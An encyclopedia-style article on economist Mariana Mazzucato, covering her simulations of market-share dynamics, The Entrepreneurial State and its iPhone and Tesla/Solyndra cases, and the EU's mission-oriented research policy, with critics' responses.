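# Mariana Mazzucato: career, books and policy work

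## Education, academic posts and first research on competition between firms

Mariana Mazzucato (born 1968) is an economist who studies how new technology develops, who pays for it and who profits from it. She is a professor at University College London (UCL), where she founded the Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose (IIPP) in 2017. Most readers know her for *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), a book about governments as early investors in technology. Governments consult her in large part because the book's argument gives ministers an economic case for investing early and choosing a direction. When Dugmore (2026) met her for *Mariana Mazzucato, rockstar economist*, a profile for the British magazine *New Statesman*, she also had meetings that day with Britain's energy department and the chief economist of the World Health Organization. Her research began with computer models of firms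 competing for customers.

### Training and posts

Mazzucato comes from Rome but grew up mostly in the United States. She earned a BA in history and international relations from Tufts University in Boston in 1990, and first encountered political economy during an exchange year at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM). She then studied economics at the New School for Social Research in New York, earning an MA in 1994 and a PhD in 1999. Willi Semmler, later her co-author, supervised her doctorate. Her committee also included the economists Duncan Foley and Lance Taylor and the sociologist Charles Tilly.

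The CV that Mazzucato publishes on her website gives these academic posts:

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1995–1997 | Adjunct professor of economics, New York University |
| 1997–1999 | Assistant professor of economics, University of Denver |
| 1998–1999 | Marie Curie postdoctoral fellow, London Business School |
| 1999–2002 | Lecturer in economics, The Open University |
| 2005–2011 | Professor of economics, The Open University |
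| 2011–2017 | RM Phillips Professor in Economics of Innovation, SPRU, University of Sussex |
| 2017– | Professor in Economics of Innovation and Public Value, UCL |

At London Business School she worked with the industrial economist Paul Geroski, and they later published together on how firms learn and grow. Her CV lists no academic rank for 2002 to 2005, but by 2004 she was directing research in the economics department of the Open University, Britain's distance-learning university. That year she also founded the university's Innovation, Knowledge and Development centre, which drew on several faculties, and she ran it until 2009. She then moved to the Science Policy Research Unit (SPRU), a centre at the University of Sussex for research on science, technology and innovation policy. She also held visiting chairs at Bocconi University in Milan (2008–2010) and at Edinburgh (2010–2013).

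### How a firm's size feeds back on its costs

Her work at the New School belongs to evolutionary economics, which studies economies as populations of differing firms that innovate, compete, grow and fail. The field draws on Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist who popularized the term "creative destruction" for the way new products and firms drive out old ones. Evolutionary economists study why firms differ and whether those differences last, whereas textbook models of competition often start from identical firms and look for the point at which the market settles.

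The starting point affects policy. Economists usually justify government action by pointing to a market failure, in which markets left alone produce too much or too little of something. Research is the usual example. A firm that pays for a discovery can seldom stop rivals from using it, so firms do less research than would be worthwhile. To identify such a failure, economists need a benchmark for the right amount, which is harder to find when the population of firms never reaches a stable state.

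In her doctoral thesis, *Four essays on evolutionary market share dynamics* (1999), Mazzucato used computer simulation to study how firms gain and lose market share. She published the core model in a 1998 journal article, "A computational model of economies of scale and market share instability", and gave it a chapter in a short book, *Firm Size, Innovation and Market Structure* (2000).

In standard economic theory, a firm with decreasing returns to scale has rising unit costs as it grows, which checks its growth, and the market settles on a single outcome. With increasing returns, unit costs fall as a firm grows, so a firm that gets ahead tends to stay ahead, and the market can settle on any of several outcomes. Mazzucato (1997), in the working-paper version of the article, reproduced both results and then made one change, so that costs always fall and a firm's size affects only how fast.

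Cantner, Savin and Vannuccini (2019), in *Replicator dynamics in value chains*, restate her cost rules and join them to an equation for market shares known as the replicator equation, which has a close relative in biology:

$$\dot{s}_i = \lambda\, s_i\,(\bar{C} - C_i), \qquad \bar{C} = \sum_j s_j C_j$$

Here $s_i$ is firm $i$'s share of the market, $C_i$ its cost per unit, and $\bar{C}$ the average unit cost in the market, with each firm counting in proportion to its share. The dot means change over time. A firm with below-average costs gains share and a firm with above-average costs loses it, at a speed that depends on $\lambda$. Costs then follow one of three rules, where $\gamma$ is the underlying rate of technical improvement:

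$$\dot{C}_i = -\gamma C_i \;\;\text{(constant)}, \qquad \dot{C}_i = -\gamma C_i (1 - s_i) \;\;\text{(decreasing)}, \qquad \dot{C}_i = -\gamma C_i s_i \;\;\text{(increasing)}$$

Small firms cut costs fastest under the decreasing rule (negative feedback from size), while big firms do under the increasing rule (positive feedback).

An example with invented numbers shows how much hangs on the choice. Firm A has 80% of the market and a unit cost of 10; firm B has 20% and a unit cost of 11. Set both $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ at 0.1. The average cost is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 11 = 10.2. In one step A's share changes by 0.1 × 0.8 × (10.2 − 10) = 0.016, so A rises to 81.6% and B falls to 18.4%. Over the same step the costs move like this:

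| Cost rule | A's new cost | B's new cost | A's cost advantage (1.00 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 9.00 | 9.90 | 0.90 |
| Decreasing | 9.80 | 10.12 | 0.32 |
| Increasing | 9.20 | 10.78 | 1.58 |

With the increasing rule, A is on its way to a monopoly. With the decreasing rule, the firms' market shares swing past half rather than settling there. B has the lower unit cost after the second step, but it is still much the smaller firm, so it keeps cutting costs faster than A. B passes A in market share at the eleventh step, when its unit cost is about 4.8 against A's 7.4. A is then the smaller firm and cuts its costs faster, but B keeps gaining share until A's unit cost falls below B's at the twenty-first step. By then B has about 84% of the market, and A starts to regain share. This is the result Mazzucato stressed in 1997, that negative feedback, which economists usually count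 on to steady a market, produces turbulence when it acts on the speed of improvement.

She then combined the two kinds of feedback to simulate the life of an industry, with market shares unstable in some periods and stable in others. Economists of innovation call the unstable regime "Schumpeter Mark I", in which newcomers do much of the innovating and leaders lose their position, and the stable one "Schumpeter Mark II", in which the leaders innovate and keep their lead.

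Two rival explanations need no such change of regime. The American economist Steven Klepper argued in 1996 that size helps innovation from the start of an industry. In his account, market shares fluctuate early on because firms enter at different times and differ randomly in their ability to innovate, and shares stabilise as a few firms pull ahead. Cantner and colleagues simulated firms that were linked in supply chains and could change partners. Market shares were volatile early on under every cost rule, including the one with increasing returns, and they present this as contradicting Mazzucato's claim that early volatility comes from decreasing returns. Their result, like hers, comes from a simulation, so it can't show that her mechanism is wrong, but it does mean that volatile shares alone are poor evidence for it.

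In the studies of the replicator equation that Cantner and colleagues review, tests on Italian steel found no convincing evidence for it, and tests on firms in the United States, France, Germany and Britain gave mixed results. A study of compact cars in Germany, a much narrower market, did find customers moving towards the better offers, as the equation predicts. One likely reason for the weaker results elsewhere is that statistics cover whole industries, and an industry usually contains several separate markets.

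### Cars and share prices

Mazzucato and Semmler used the American car industry as a real case because it had long records of market shares, innovations and share prices. They published a first study in 1999, then summarised its findings and built on them in *The determinants of stock price volatility* (2002). The industry had 275 producers in 1909 and about a dozen by 1950. Market shares swung widely in the early decades and then settled, until small cars, many of them Japanese, upset the ranking again in the 1970s.

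They follow Ford's loss of the lead to General Motors (GM) more closely than any other episode. GM overtook Ford in innovations per year around 1922 and in market share about five years later. Its relative share price responded only about eight years after the rise in innovation. They argue that this is because a firm pays for an innovation immediately but earns from it later.

This only partly fits the 1998 model. Mazzucato and Semmler cite counts by Klepper and Kenneth Simons in which Ford and GM together made only about a third of the major product innovations between 1895 and 1922, less than their share of the market after the number of carmakers began to fall. Small firms therefore made more of these innovations than their market share would suggest. But in the same counts, Ford made nearly all the major innovations in production methods from 1907 to 1920, and these are the kind that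 lower unit costs. The small carmakers' advantage was in making better cars, which fits the model only if "cost" means cost for a given quality.

The 1999 study was mainly about share prices. Financial economists had long known that share prices move much more than the underlying profits and dividends seem to justify, a pattern called "excess volatility". They usually attributed it to moods and herd behaviour among investors across the whole economy. Mazzucato and Semmler found that in the car industry, excess volatility and average price-earnings ratios (share price divided by yearly profit per share) were both higher in the early, unstable phase than in the later one. But share prices and price-earnings ratios varied more from firm to firm in the later phase. One reading they suggest is that investors take instability as a sign of growth to come but cannot tell which firm will have it.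 They therefore pay a lot for shares across the industry but hesitate to bet heavily on the current leader.

The evidence covers one industry in one country, and its share prices begin only in 1918, when car stocks started trading, so the financial comparison leaves out the industry's first two decades. Still, market-wide moods can't easily explain why volatility would follow the stages of a particular industry.

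The 2002 paper adds a mathematical model with two groups of firms, innovators and incumbents. Innovators spend money on a new technology in the hope of earning a "technological rent". Economic rent is income beyond what was needed to produce the good or service, and it usually comes from controlling something scarce, in this case a technology that others don't yet have. Innovators grow at the expense of incumbents, much as predators do at the expense of prey. Knowledge also leaks to the incumbents, who survive by learning, and growing competition slowly reduces the rent. In the simulations, the innovators' share price rises late and then stays high for a long time, much as GM's did. The parameters were chosen rather than estimated from the car data, so the match shows that the explanation is coherent, not whether it is correct. Rent in this model is a reward that draws firms into innovation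 and then erodes, whereas much of Mazzucato's later work concerns rents that persist.

She continued her work on share prices with the economist Massimiliano Tancioni. Mazzucato and Tancioni (2005) proposed measuring creative destruction by changes in the ranking of firms, because a radical innovation helps some firms and ruins others while the industry's totals may barely change. An index of market-share instability measures these changes directly. They argued that excess volatility and idiosyncratic risk, the part of a share's price movement that it doesn't share with the whole market, seem to capture them too. Through this research, which included articles with Tancioni in 2008 and 2012, she found that share prices are most volatile when innovation is most radical, both for single firms and for whole industries. If that holds generally, private investors find a firm hardest to value when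 its technology is newest.

Between 2009 and 2012 Mazzucato coordinated FINNOV (Finance, Innovation and Growth), a collaborative research project funded by the European Union's Seventh Framework Programme. It studied how financial markets and innovation help and harm each other. Her articles from around that time show her interests shifting from share prices to the financing of firms. In 2012 she and Pelin Demirel examined whether research spending helps firms grow, and in 2013 she wrote about finance as a source of "destructive creation". Another 2013 article, written with the economist William Lazonick, examined who bears the risks of innovation and who gets the rewards.

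### Honours

Mazzucato's CV lists the Leontief Prize for advancing the frontiers of economic thought (2018), the Madame de Staël Prize of the federation of European academies (2019) and the John von Neumann Award of Rajk László College (2020). Italy made her a Grand Officer of its Order of Merit in 2021. The order is the republic's most senior, but Grand Officer ranks below Knight Grand Cross, so the short biography she publishes slightly overstates the award by describing it as the country's highest civilian honour. Pope Francis appointed her to the Pontifical Academy for Life in 2022, and in 2025 she became a Commander of the Order of the British Empire (CBE).

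## The state as investor in new technology

Mazzucato first made the argument she is known for in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2011), a pamphlet for the British think tank Demos, when many governments were cutting spending after the financial crisis. She expanded it into a book of the same name in 2013, while at SPRU. She argues that radical new technology is so uncertain that private investors hold back until someone else has shown it can work, and that public agencies often did this in the United States. An "entrepreneurial state", in her sense, makes these early, high-risk investments before private investors will. In her view, economists' case for public research as a remedy for market failure doesn't explain how far towards commercialization the agencies supported technologies, or how they chose what to back. She also argues that taxpayers should share in the reward because they took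 much of the risk.

### Why private investors wait

The argument relies on the American economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where the odds can be calculated, as in roulette, and uncertainty, where they can't, as with investment in an untried technology. Lazonick and Mazzucato (2013), in *The risk-reward nexus in the innovation-inequality relationship*, add that an innovating firm can't even know in advance what the whole effort will cost. This fits Mazzucato's earlier finding that share prices swing most when innovation is most radical.

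In *From Market Fixing to Market-Creating*, Mazzucato (2015) writes that businesses entered information technology, biotechnology and nanotechnology only after public agencies had absorbed much of the uncertainty. The agencies she mentions most are DARPA, which funds advanced research for the US Department of Defense, and the National Institutes of Health, which spent $32 billion in 2012.

The flat-panel display, one of the book's own cases, supports this claim only in part. Nintil's *The Entrepreneurial State: The case of the iPhone* goes through the references in Mazzucato's iPhone chapter one by one and draws a fuller history from them. In the 1970s the engineer Peter Brody developed displays at the electrical company Westinghouse, with nearly all the funding coming from the US Army. But a team at another private company, RCA, had already built a small display of the same type in 1968.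 After Brody left Westinghouse, his new firm Panelvision raised about $13 million from venture capitalists between 1979 and 1984 and was the first to bring such screens to market. Its investors gave up when faced with the cost of competing with Japanese rivals in mass production.

Private money came earlier than her account implies, though at Westinghouse the Army's money came first. When the investors left, they were worried about strong competitors, which is a different problem from not knowing whether a technology will work.

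### The iPhone

The best-known chapter takes the iPhone apart and traces its technologies to public funding. Mazzucato writes that "nearly every state-of-the-art technology" in Apple's devices came out of research that governments and the military supported. In a review, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *You Didn't Build That*, the count is 12 technologies. She returns most often to these four:

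| Technology | Public funding | How far the funding went |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | DARPA | From basic research to early finance for companies |
| GPS | The US military's Navstar satellite programme | The entire system, which the US government built and still runs |
| Multi-touch screen | The National Science Foundation and a CIA-linked fellowship programme | Research at the University of Delaware; two researchers then founded FingerWorks, which Apple bought in 2005 |
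| Siri (voice assistant) | A DARPA contract with the Stanford Research Institute in 2000 | An assistant for military personnel; the institute then launched a company, which Apple bought in 2010 |

She contrasts this with Apple's own research spending, which fell from about 8% of revenue in 2001 to 2.2% in 2011, far below Microsoft's or Google's share, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's review of the book, *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013). Apple's research budget grew over those years but its sales grew faster, so the comparison is less damning than it looks. Mazzucato prefers to read the figures as showing that Apple mainly integrates technologies that others developed.

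GPS is her strongest case, since no company would have launched a constellation of navigation satellites in the 1970s for customers who didn't yet exist. The touchscreen is a much weaker case. Bill Buxton, who worked on an early multi-touch tablet at the University of Toronto, points out that multi-touch devices existed before the first Macintosh went on sale in January 1984. His *Multi-Touch Systems that I Have Known and Loved* also describes a multi-touch display from Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. Public grants did support the two Delaware researchers, Wayne Westerman and John Elias, but the pair came to touch tablets by accident while working on circuits modelled on the nervous system, and their head of department paid for the first prototype.

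The chapter also covers the iPod's hard drive. In 1988 Albert Fert and Peter Grünberg independently discovered a magnetic effect that later allowed far denser storage. Mazzucato uses the case to argue that governments helped with commercialisation as well as research. But as Nintil points out, her own source credits IBM with commercialising the effect. IBM's researchers tested more than 30,000 combinations of materials, and the company had drives on sale by 1997. DARPA did fund work on the effect from 1995, but to develop a different kind of computer memory.

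Christian Sandström, a Swedish innovation researcher, finds Mazzucato's list of important smartphone parts misleading because it omits the transistor, the integrated circuit and the digital image sensor, which he credits to commercial firms. Johan Norberg, a Swedish historian of ideas, repeats the point in *The Capitalist Manifesto* (2023). Firms and the government both contributed to these parts. The transistor came from Bell Labs, and engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild made the first integrated circuits. But the US military and NASA bought most of the early integrated circuits, which helped lower the price, and in the 1990s a NASA laboratory developed the type of image sensor used in today's phones.

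Richard Jones makes a friendlier objection in *Did the government build the iPhone?*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. He welcomes the history but thinks it underplays Apple's work in combining many technologies into one coherent design. *The Entrepreneurial State* does credit the "genius of Jobs and his large team" for design and integration. A later summary of the book on Mazzucato's website is less careful, dropping the "nearly" and stating that the government funded every technology that makes the iPhone "smart".

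The chapter shows that public money often funded the work that led to the iPhone's parts, but not that each part needed it. For example, Microsoft and Google built their own voice assistants, so phones would probably have had one without DARPA, though perhaps later.

### Choosing what to fund

In standard theory, a market failure justifies government action only if officials expect the benefits to outweigh the harm they might do through favouritism or bad choices. Mazzucato accepts that this test works for limited repairs to existing markets, but argues that it gives officials little help when a market doesn't exist yet. A cost-benefit analysis compares foreseeable results, and the builders of the early internet couldn't have foreseen most of the results of their work.

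She borrows part of her alternative from evolutionary economics. Engineers tend to look for improvements within an established line of technology and overlook possibilities outside it. Prices therefore affect how fast technology advances more than where it is heading. She concludes that governments should "tilt" the playing field towards chosen goals. She calls this market shaping, meaning policy that creates markets and sets their direction rather than correcting their failures.

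However, market-failure theory can justify more state investment than her criticism suggests. By her own summary, it can support public loans, grants or shares in innovative firms when private lenders can't tell good borrowers from bad ones. It offers less guidance on which technologies to fund. A carbon tax, for instance, would push investors away from coal, but an energy agency would still need another basis for choosing between research on batteries and nuclear reactors.

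In 2013 a reviewer in *The Economist* praised the book for recognising the state's part in technological breakthroughs, but found it too hard on business and complained that it neglected failed public investments and what separates them from successful ones. Mazzucato replies that some failure is part of investing in new technology. The Concorde airliner failed and the internet succeeded, and she wants governments to judge such investments as a portfolio, as venture capitalists do. She also wants internal checks to stop an agency from persisting with a bad choice. But she doesn't explain how an agency should recognise a bad choice, beyond saying that it needs a broader idea of public value. This is a serious gap, because an official who can't tell a slow success from a failure can't know when to stop funding a project.

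### Who takes the risk and who gets the reward

Lazonick and Mazzucato argue that taxpayers and workers, like shareholders, take risks without a guaranteed return. Taxpayers fund research with no promised return, and workers put in extra effort in the hope of a career that the company may later cut short. This argument answers a common defence of high returns for shareholders, which is that everyone else in a company has a guaranteed payment, such as wages or interest, while shareholders get whatever is left, if anything. Lazonick and Mazzucato add that most shareholders bought their shares from other shareholders, so their money never reached the company, and that they can usually sell quickly if things go badly.

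Lazonick and Mazzucato argue that rewards become separated from risks because innovation is cumulative, and years can pass between the first public grant and the first profit. People who control finance near the end of that process can take much more than they contributed, for example through a stock-market flotation or through share buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares and so tends to raise their price. Lazonick and Mazzucato call this value extraction, which means gaining income by taking existing wealth rather than producing new wealth. They calculate that 459 large American companies spent about $2.6 trillion, or 54% of their profits, on buybacks over a decade, and another 40% on dividends.

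They would ban or sharply limit buybacks and give the state a direct return on successful investments. The state could keep a "golden share" of the income from patents that grew out of public research, or make loans whose repayments rise with the borrower's income. They cite Brazil's state development bank as a public investor that already profits, and link its 21% return on equity to its investments in biotechnology and renewable energy.

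It is hard to work out how much anyone is owed. Lazonick and Mazzucato concede that contributions to a collective process are difficult to measure, though they think clearly unfair divisions are easy to recognise. Stian Westlake, then at the British innovation foundation Nesta, argued in 2014 that the public already receives a large share, through taxes and through products worth more to consumers than they cost. He also doubted that a government could in practice charge the firms that had used its research. Writing in the New Statesman, Mazzucato agreed that taxes should in theory repay the state, but said that some of the companies that gain most from innovation pay little tax. She thus answered his point about taxes but not the one about consumers, and her argument supports closing tax loopholes as much as taking shares in companies.

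### Tesla and Solyndra

Her favourite illustration is a pair of "nearly identical loan guarantees" from the American government in 2009: $465 million for the electric-car maker Tesla and $500 million for the solar-panel maker Solyndra. Solyndra went bankrupt two years later and taxpayers bore the loss. Tesla succeeded and, she writes, the government "received nothing" from its success. She makes the comparison in *The state is America's biggest venture capitalist. Tesla and Solyndra prove it* (Mazzucato, 2026), an excerpt in *Fortune* from her book *The Common Good Economy*.

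Official records differ on several details. The Department of Energy says it issued Tesla a direct loan in January 2010. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc* (2015) puts Solyndra's guarantee at $535 million, of which the company drew a little over $500 million.

| | Tesla | Solyndra |
|---|---|---|
| Form of support | Direct loan | Loan with a full government guarantee |
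| Sum approved | $465 million | $535 million |
| Outcome | Repaid in May 2013, nine years early | Bankrupt in 2011 |
| Result for taxpayers | About $26 million in interest and other payments | A loss of probably more than $500 million |

In *Tesla repays entire DOE loan*, the car website InsideEVs calculated the $26 million figure from the terms of the loan. "Nothing" is therefore too strong, though the payments would have covered only about 5% of the loss on Solyndra. The inspector general also found that Solyndra's officials had misrepresented facts to get the guarantee, so uncertainty about the technology wasn't the only problem.

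Mazzucato writes that the government would have received three million Tesla shares only if the company failed. The terms in Tesla's stock-market filings are slightly different. The department held warrants, or rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for about three million shares. It could have used them in stages from late 2018 if Tesla still owed money on the loan, but Tesla cancelled them by repaying early. Her criticism still holds, because the faster Tesla prospered and repaid the loan, the less the public stood to gain.

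Mazzucato overstates what a stake in Tesla would have been worth at the time. She gives the company's share price in 2013 as between $258 and $479. Autoblog's *Tesla pays back $465M DOE loan* (2013) puts it at $33.87 on 1 January and $87.24 on the day of the repayment. At the second price, three million shares were worth about $262 million, roughly half the loss on Solyndra. At her prices, they would have more than covered the loss. Tesla's shares later rose enormously, so a government that kept them would have gained far more than it lost, but only by keeping a large bet on a single car company for years.

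The wider loan programme also performed better than the Solyndra case suggests. A repost of the department's figures, *Tesla Automotive Repaid $465 Million Government Loan* (2013), puts losses at about 2% of a $34 billion portfolio, or around $680 million. A lender can cover losses on that scale by charging slightly more interest, so the stronger argument for owning shares is that returns from a few big successes could pay for new investments.

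### Conditions on public money

Besides taking shares, governments can secure a public return through conditionality, which means attaching requirements to the public money a firm receives. In 2023 Mazzucato and the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik grouped these conditions by what the firm must do: make the product affordable and widely available, direct its work towards a public goal, share its profits, or reinvest them. In *The inclusive entrepreneurial state* (2022), a paper for Britain's Institute for Fiscal Studies, Mazzucato argues for building a fair distribution into innovation from the start, so that governments have less to redistribute afterwards.

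Her main example is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which offered about $53 billion to support semiconductor manufacturing in the United States. As Mazzucato describes the terms, companies couldn't spend the money on buybacks or dividends. Those with projects above $150 million had to share profits above a certain threshold with the government and provide plans for their workers' childcare. She would also have required seats for workers on company boards.

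Supporters of the "abundance" agenda, who blame excessive rules for holding back construction and growth, see such terms as one reason public projects are slow and expensive. Mazzucato replies that every contract has terms and that the right ones can push firms to invest, but she concedes that too many would stifle enterprise. The two sides therefore disagree about how many are too many, and she offers no test for that. A requirement to reinvest profits is more directly related to innovation than a requirement to have a childcare plan, so the two need separate justifications.

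### Evidence beyond the case studies

Norberg's broadest criticism is that Mazzucato relies on stories about successful public projects, which cannot show overall effects. The book also draws on some wider evidence, including a study, highlighted by the *New York Review of Books*, of the hundred top inventions that *R&D Magazine* lists each year. In 2006, only 27 of them came from a single firm working without government or a government-funded partner. This shows how common public involvement was among the winners, but the list leaves out failures, and the figure treats small and large grants alike.

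Mazzucato has since tried to measure how public spending on innovation affects whole economies. In "Directed innovation policies and the supermultiplier" (2021), she and the economist Matteo Deleidi analyzed postwar American data with a statistical model that tracks how several economic measures respond to one another over time. They found that public spending on mission-oriented innovation, which pursues a set public goal, raised both national output and private research spending more than general public spending did. In 2024, they and Giovanna Ciaffi published a study of OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, which also found that public investment in research had larger effects on output and business research than other kinds of public spending.

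Mazzucato co-wrote both studies, so independent estimates carry extra weight. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, estimates how public research funding affects private research spending. To isolate that effect, it uses changes in defence research budgets, which depend more on politics and military threats than on an industry's commercial prospects. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, firms there increased their own research spending by roughly 5%. This is evidence against the old worry that public research merely displaces private research. It supports Mazzucato's case for spending more, but it doesn't test whether agencies that choose a direction get better results than agencies that fund research broadly.

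## Missions, the UCL institute and advice to governments

Mazzucato proposes that governments choose a direction by setting missions. A mission is a public goal with a measurable target and a deadline, which many sectors work towards by different routes. She has promoted the idea since 2017 through IIPP and as an adviser to governments. The European Union built it into its main research programme, and EU officials and auditors have since published their findings on it.

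The UCL Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose (IIPP) belongs to the Bartlett, UCL's faculty of the built environment, rather than to its economics department. The institute says it aims to rethink the economics that civil servants learn and to redesign public organisations around missions. It teaches a master's degree in public administration and runs a network in which innovation agencies from different countries compare how they set goals, build skills and measure results. Mazzucato has been its director since it was founded, according to her CV.

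### From challenge to mission

From 2017 to 2019 Mazzucato was special adviser to Carlos Moedas, the European commissioner for research, science and innovation. He asked her how missions could guide the EU's next research programme, and she answered in *Mission-Oriented Research & Innovation in the European Union* (2018).

The EU already grouped much of its research under seven "societal challenges", which Mazzucato thought were too broad to act on. The projects funded under them had clear objectives, but each could succeed without making much difference to the challenge. A mission is narrower than a challenge and broader than a project. It is defined by a problem rather than an industry or a technology, and how people solve the problem is left open. In an article for Social Europe, she added that this makes industrial policy harder for any one industry to capture.

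Mazzucato's model for missions is the Apollo programme. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back before the end of the decade. Meeting that goal took new work in food, medicine, materials and electronics as well as aerospace, and many of the smaller projects failed. Mazzucato accepts that Apollo was mainly a technical feat and that today's challenges are harder. She cites the American economist Richard Nelson, who asked why a country that could reach the Moon could not fix its slums, and concluded that science and technology alone could not solve such problems.

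She gives five criteria for choosing a mission and applies them to three invented examples. One is "100 carbon neutral cities by 2030":

| Criterion | How the cities example meets it |
|---|---|
| Bold, inspiring and relevant to society | Cleaner air for about 40% of Europe's urban population |
| A clear direction, with a measurable target and a deadline | 100 cities with net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2030 |
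| Ambitious but realistic research and innovation | Work ranging from basic research on carbon-absorbing building materials to new ways of moving people and freight |
| Cooperation across disciplines, sectors and kinds of organisation | Energy, construction, property, transport and food, with planners, social workers and residents all taking part |
| Several possible solutions, developed from the bottom up | Separate projects on renewable energy at home, electric transport and efficient buildings |

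The challenge here is climate change, and the target lets officials check progress city by city. Individual projects would contribute to the target, for instance by developing buildings with carbon-absorbing components or linking a city's food industry to nearby farms. No single project could make a city carbon neutral, so Mazzucato wants officials to judge proposals partly by how they fit together. Her other examples of targets are cutting the plastic entering the sea by 90% and halving the human burden of dementia.

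A clear target can still be a poor one. In the same report, Mazzucato praises Germany's energy transition, the *Energiewende*, for turning the challenge of cutting carbon emissions into clear targets, including an end to nuclear power by 2022. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, a few months late. But nuclear plants emit almost no carbon, so closing them made it harder to cut emissions. The target was measurable, had a deadline and grew out of a popular movement, but none of the five criteria requires evidence that hitting the target is a good way to meet the challenge.

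### When to stop

*The Entrepreneurial State* left open how an agency should recognise a bad choice. Mazzucato's 2018 report partly answers this by recommending intermediate milestones and public data on progress. Projects would receive each stage of funding only after reaching a milestone, and managers could move funds away from projects that weren't contributing. If the data consistently showed that the goal was out of reach, the EU could end the mission.

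She then weakens the test by allowing that a mission that misses its goal might still count as at least a partial success if it produces useful spillovers elsewhere in the economy. The internet is her example of a valuable result that nobody had set as a goal. But almost any large research programme produces some spillovers, often years later, so defenders of a failing mission could nearly always point to them or promise them. A fairer test would compare the mission's spillovers with what the same money might have produced in ordinary research grants.

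### Missions in Horizon Europe

The EU wrote missions into the law establishing Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027. Expert boards proposed missions, and the European Commission launched five in September 2021. Mazzucato had offered her examples only as illustrations, but her example of carbon-neutral cities became one of the five with little change. Over the first three years, the missions accounted for 10% of the budget for the part of the programme on global challenges and industry.

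The fullest account of their results is the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025), which covers progress to about the end of 2024:

| Mission | Goal for 2030 | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 100 climate-neutral and smart cities | 53 cities with approved plans; none yet climate neutral |
| Climate adaptation | 150 regions and communities resilient to climate change | 145 regions receiving support |
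| Soil | 100 "living labs" and model sites for healthy soil | First 25 living labs set up |
| Ocean and waters | Restored ocean and waters | 225 demonstration sites |
| Cancer | Better lives for more than 3 million people | 20 clinical trials with over 3,000 patients; number of people helped not yet known |

The main problem with the right-hand column is that it lists almost entirely activities rather than results. It would be unfair to expect climate-neutral cities six years before the deadline, but setting up a demonstration site does not in itself restore an ocean, and a region that receives support may or may not become more resilient. Counting living labs measures the soil mission's progress directly only because the mission's goal is to set them up.

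Later figures have the same weakness. e-mc2's *EU Cities Mission marks milestone*, a repost of an official announcement, reports that 103 cities have approved plans and treats this as exceeding the objective of supporting 100 cities in their plans. Mazzucato's example was stricter, since only cities that had reached net zero counted. The headline figure in the European Commission's *EU Mission on Adaptation to Climate Change publishes its 2025/26 Activity Report* (2026) is more than 400 participating local and regional authorities.

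The Commission concluded that the missions were moving towards their goals "despite a cumbersome governance system and an incomplete monitoring framework". The law required indicators and milestones, yet more than three years after the launch officials still hadn't settled how to monitor and evaluate the missions. UKRO's *Results of the First Review of EU Missions Published* reports that the Commission's earlier review, in 2023, found the missions on track for 2030, but that is hard to believe without a settled way to measure progress. The lack of agreed indicators also undermines Mazzucato's plan for paying in stages, since nobody can tell whether a mission has met the conditions for its next payment.

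Other people involved were lukewarm. In the Commission's consultation, 52% of respondents thought that creating the missions had strengthened the impact of European research at least somewhat, but only 20% were satisfied with the missions' progress, while 12% were dissatisfied and most were neither. An expert group found in 2024 that countries took up a mission fastest where it matched policies they already had, so missions may reinforce existing policy more than they set a new direction.

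An earlier EU programme for "smart cities" had produced workable solutions, but the European Court of Auditors (2023) found that poor coordination with the cities mission might keep them from spreading. Joining up separate efforts was one of the main things Mazzucato expected missions to do.

The missions come closer to her advice on public involvement. In 2019 Mazzucato argued that citizens must help formulate missions, or people would see the missions as imposed from above. Citizens or users have helped design the research in two-thirds of mission projects, compared with about half of projects across Horizon Europe. That gives them a say in how researchers pursue a mission, but much less say in which missions the EU chooses.

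The missions will probably outlast the current programme. The Commission wants to keep them in the next one, which would run from 2028 to 2034 with a budget of €175 billion. In June 2026, ambassadors from the member states backed a text that would continue to fund the missions' research and innovation work, according to the Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026). But the European Court of Auditors warned in *Opinion 02/2026* (2026) that most of the indicators proposed for the new programme again measure outputs rather than results.

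### Honest feedback and able officials

Mazzucato brought the argument to a wider audience in *Mission Economy* (2021), which uses Apollo as a guide to how governments could take risks and work with business. The British economist John Kay reviewed it critically in the *Financial Times*. He argued that Apollo worked because its goal was specific and limited, the basic science was well understood, and politicians wanted it badly enough to pay for overruns. President Nixon's "war on cancer" copied Apollo and failed because scientists knew too little about the disease. Kay also doubted that politically directed projects get honest feedback, because the people running them have strong reasons to report progress, whereas a firm with a bad product loses customers.

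The European record supports much of this. The cancer mission is still struggling to define an improved life when the disease can return after treatment. The missions also have far less money than Apollo had. Horizon Europe provides only about 10% of public research spending in the EU, and the missions received a tenth of one part of it, so they directed less than 1% of the total. The record on feedback is mixed. Commission officials published the criticisms of their own missions, and independent auditors added more, but the EU has no rule requiring it to stop a mission when the findings are bad.

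Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, objects that Mazzucato pays too little attention to how governments fail and to officials' incentives. Mazzucato usually answers that governments fail when they lack capacity, and that they lack it partly because they have stopped investing in it. In her 2018 report she points to agencies such as DARPA and Sweden's Vinnova, which accept risk, hire leading scientists for limited periods and keep expertise in-house. She complains that public bodies increasingly pay outsiders even to evaluate their own programmes.

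She and Rosie Collington expanded this complaint into *The Big Con* (2023), a book about the consulting industry. They argue that a government that hires consultants for a task doesn't learn how to do it, and so needs consultants again the next time. They also argue that consultants profit from looking competent whether or not their advice works, and that the public bears most of the cost when it fails. Mazzucato often quotes Ernest Brackett, who ran procurement at NASA during Apollo. He warned that if the agency lost its own expertise it would fall for "brochuremanship", because it could no longer judge whether contractors were as good as their brochures claimed.

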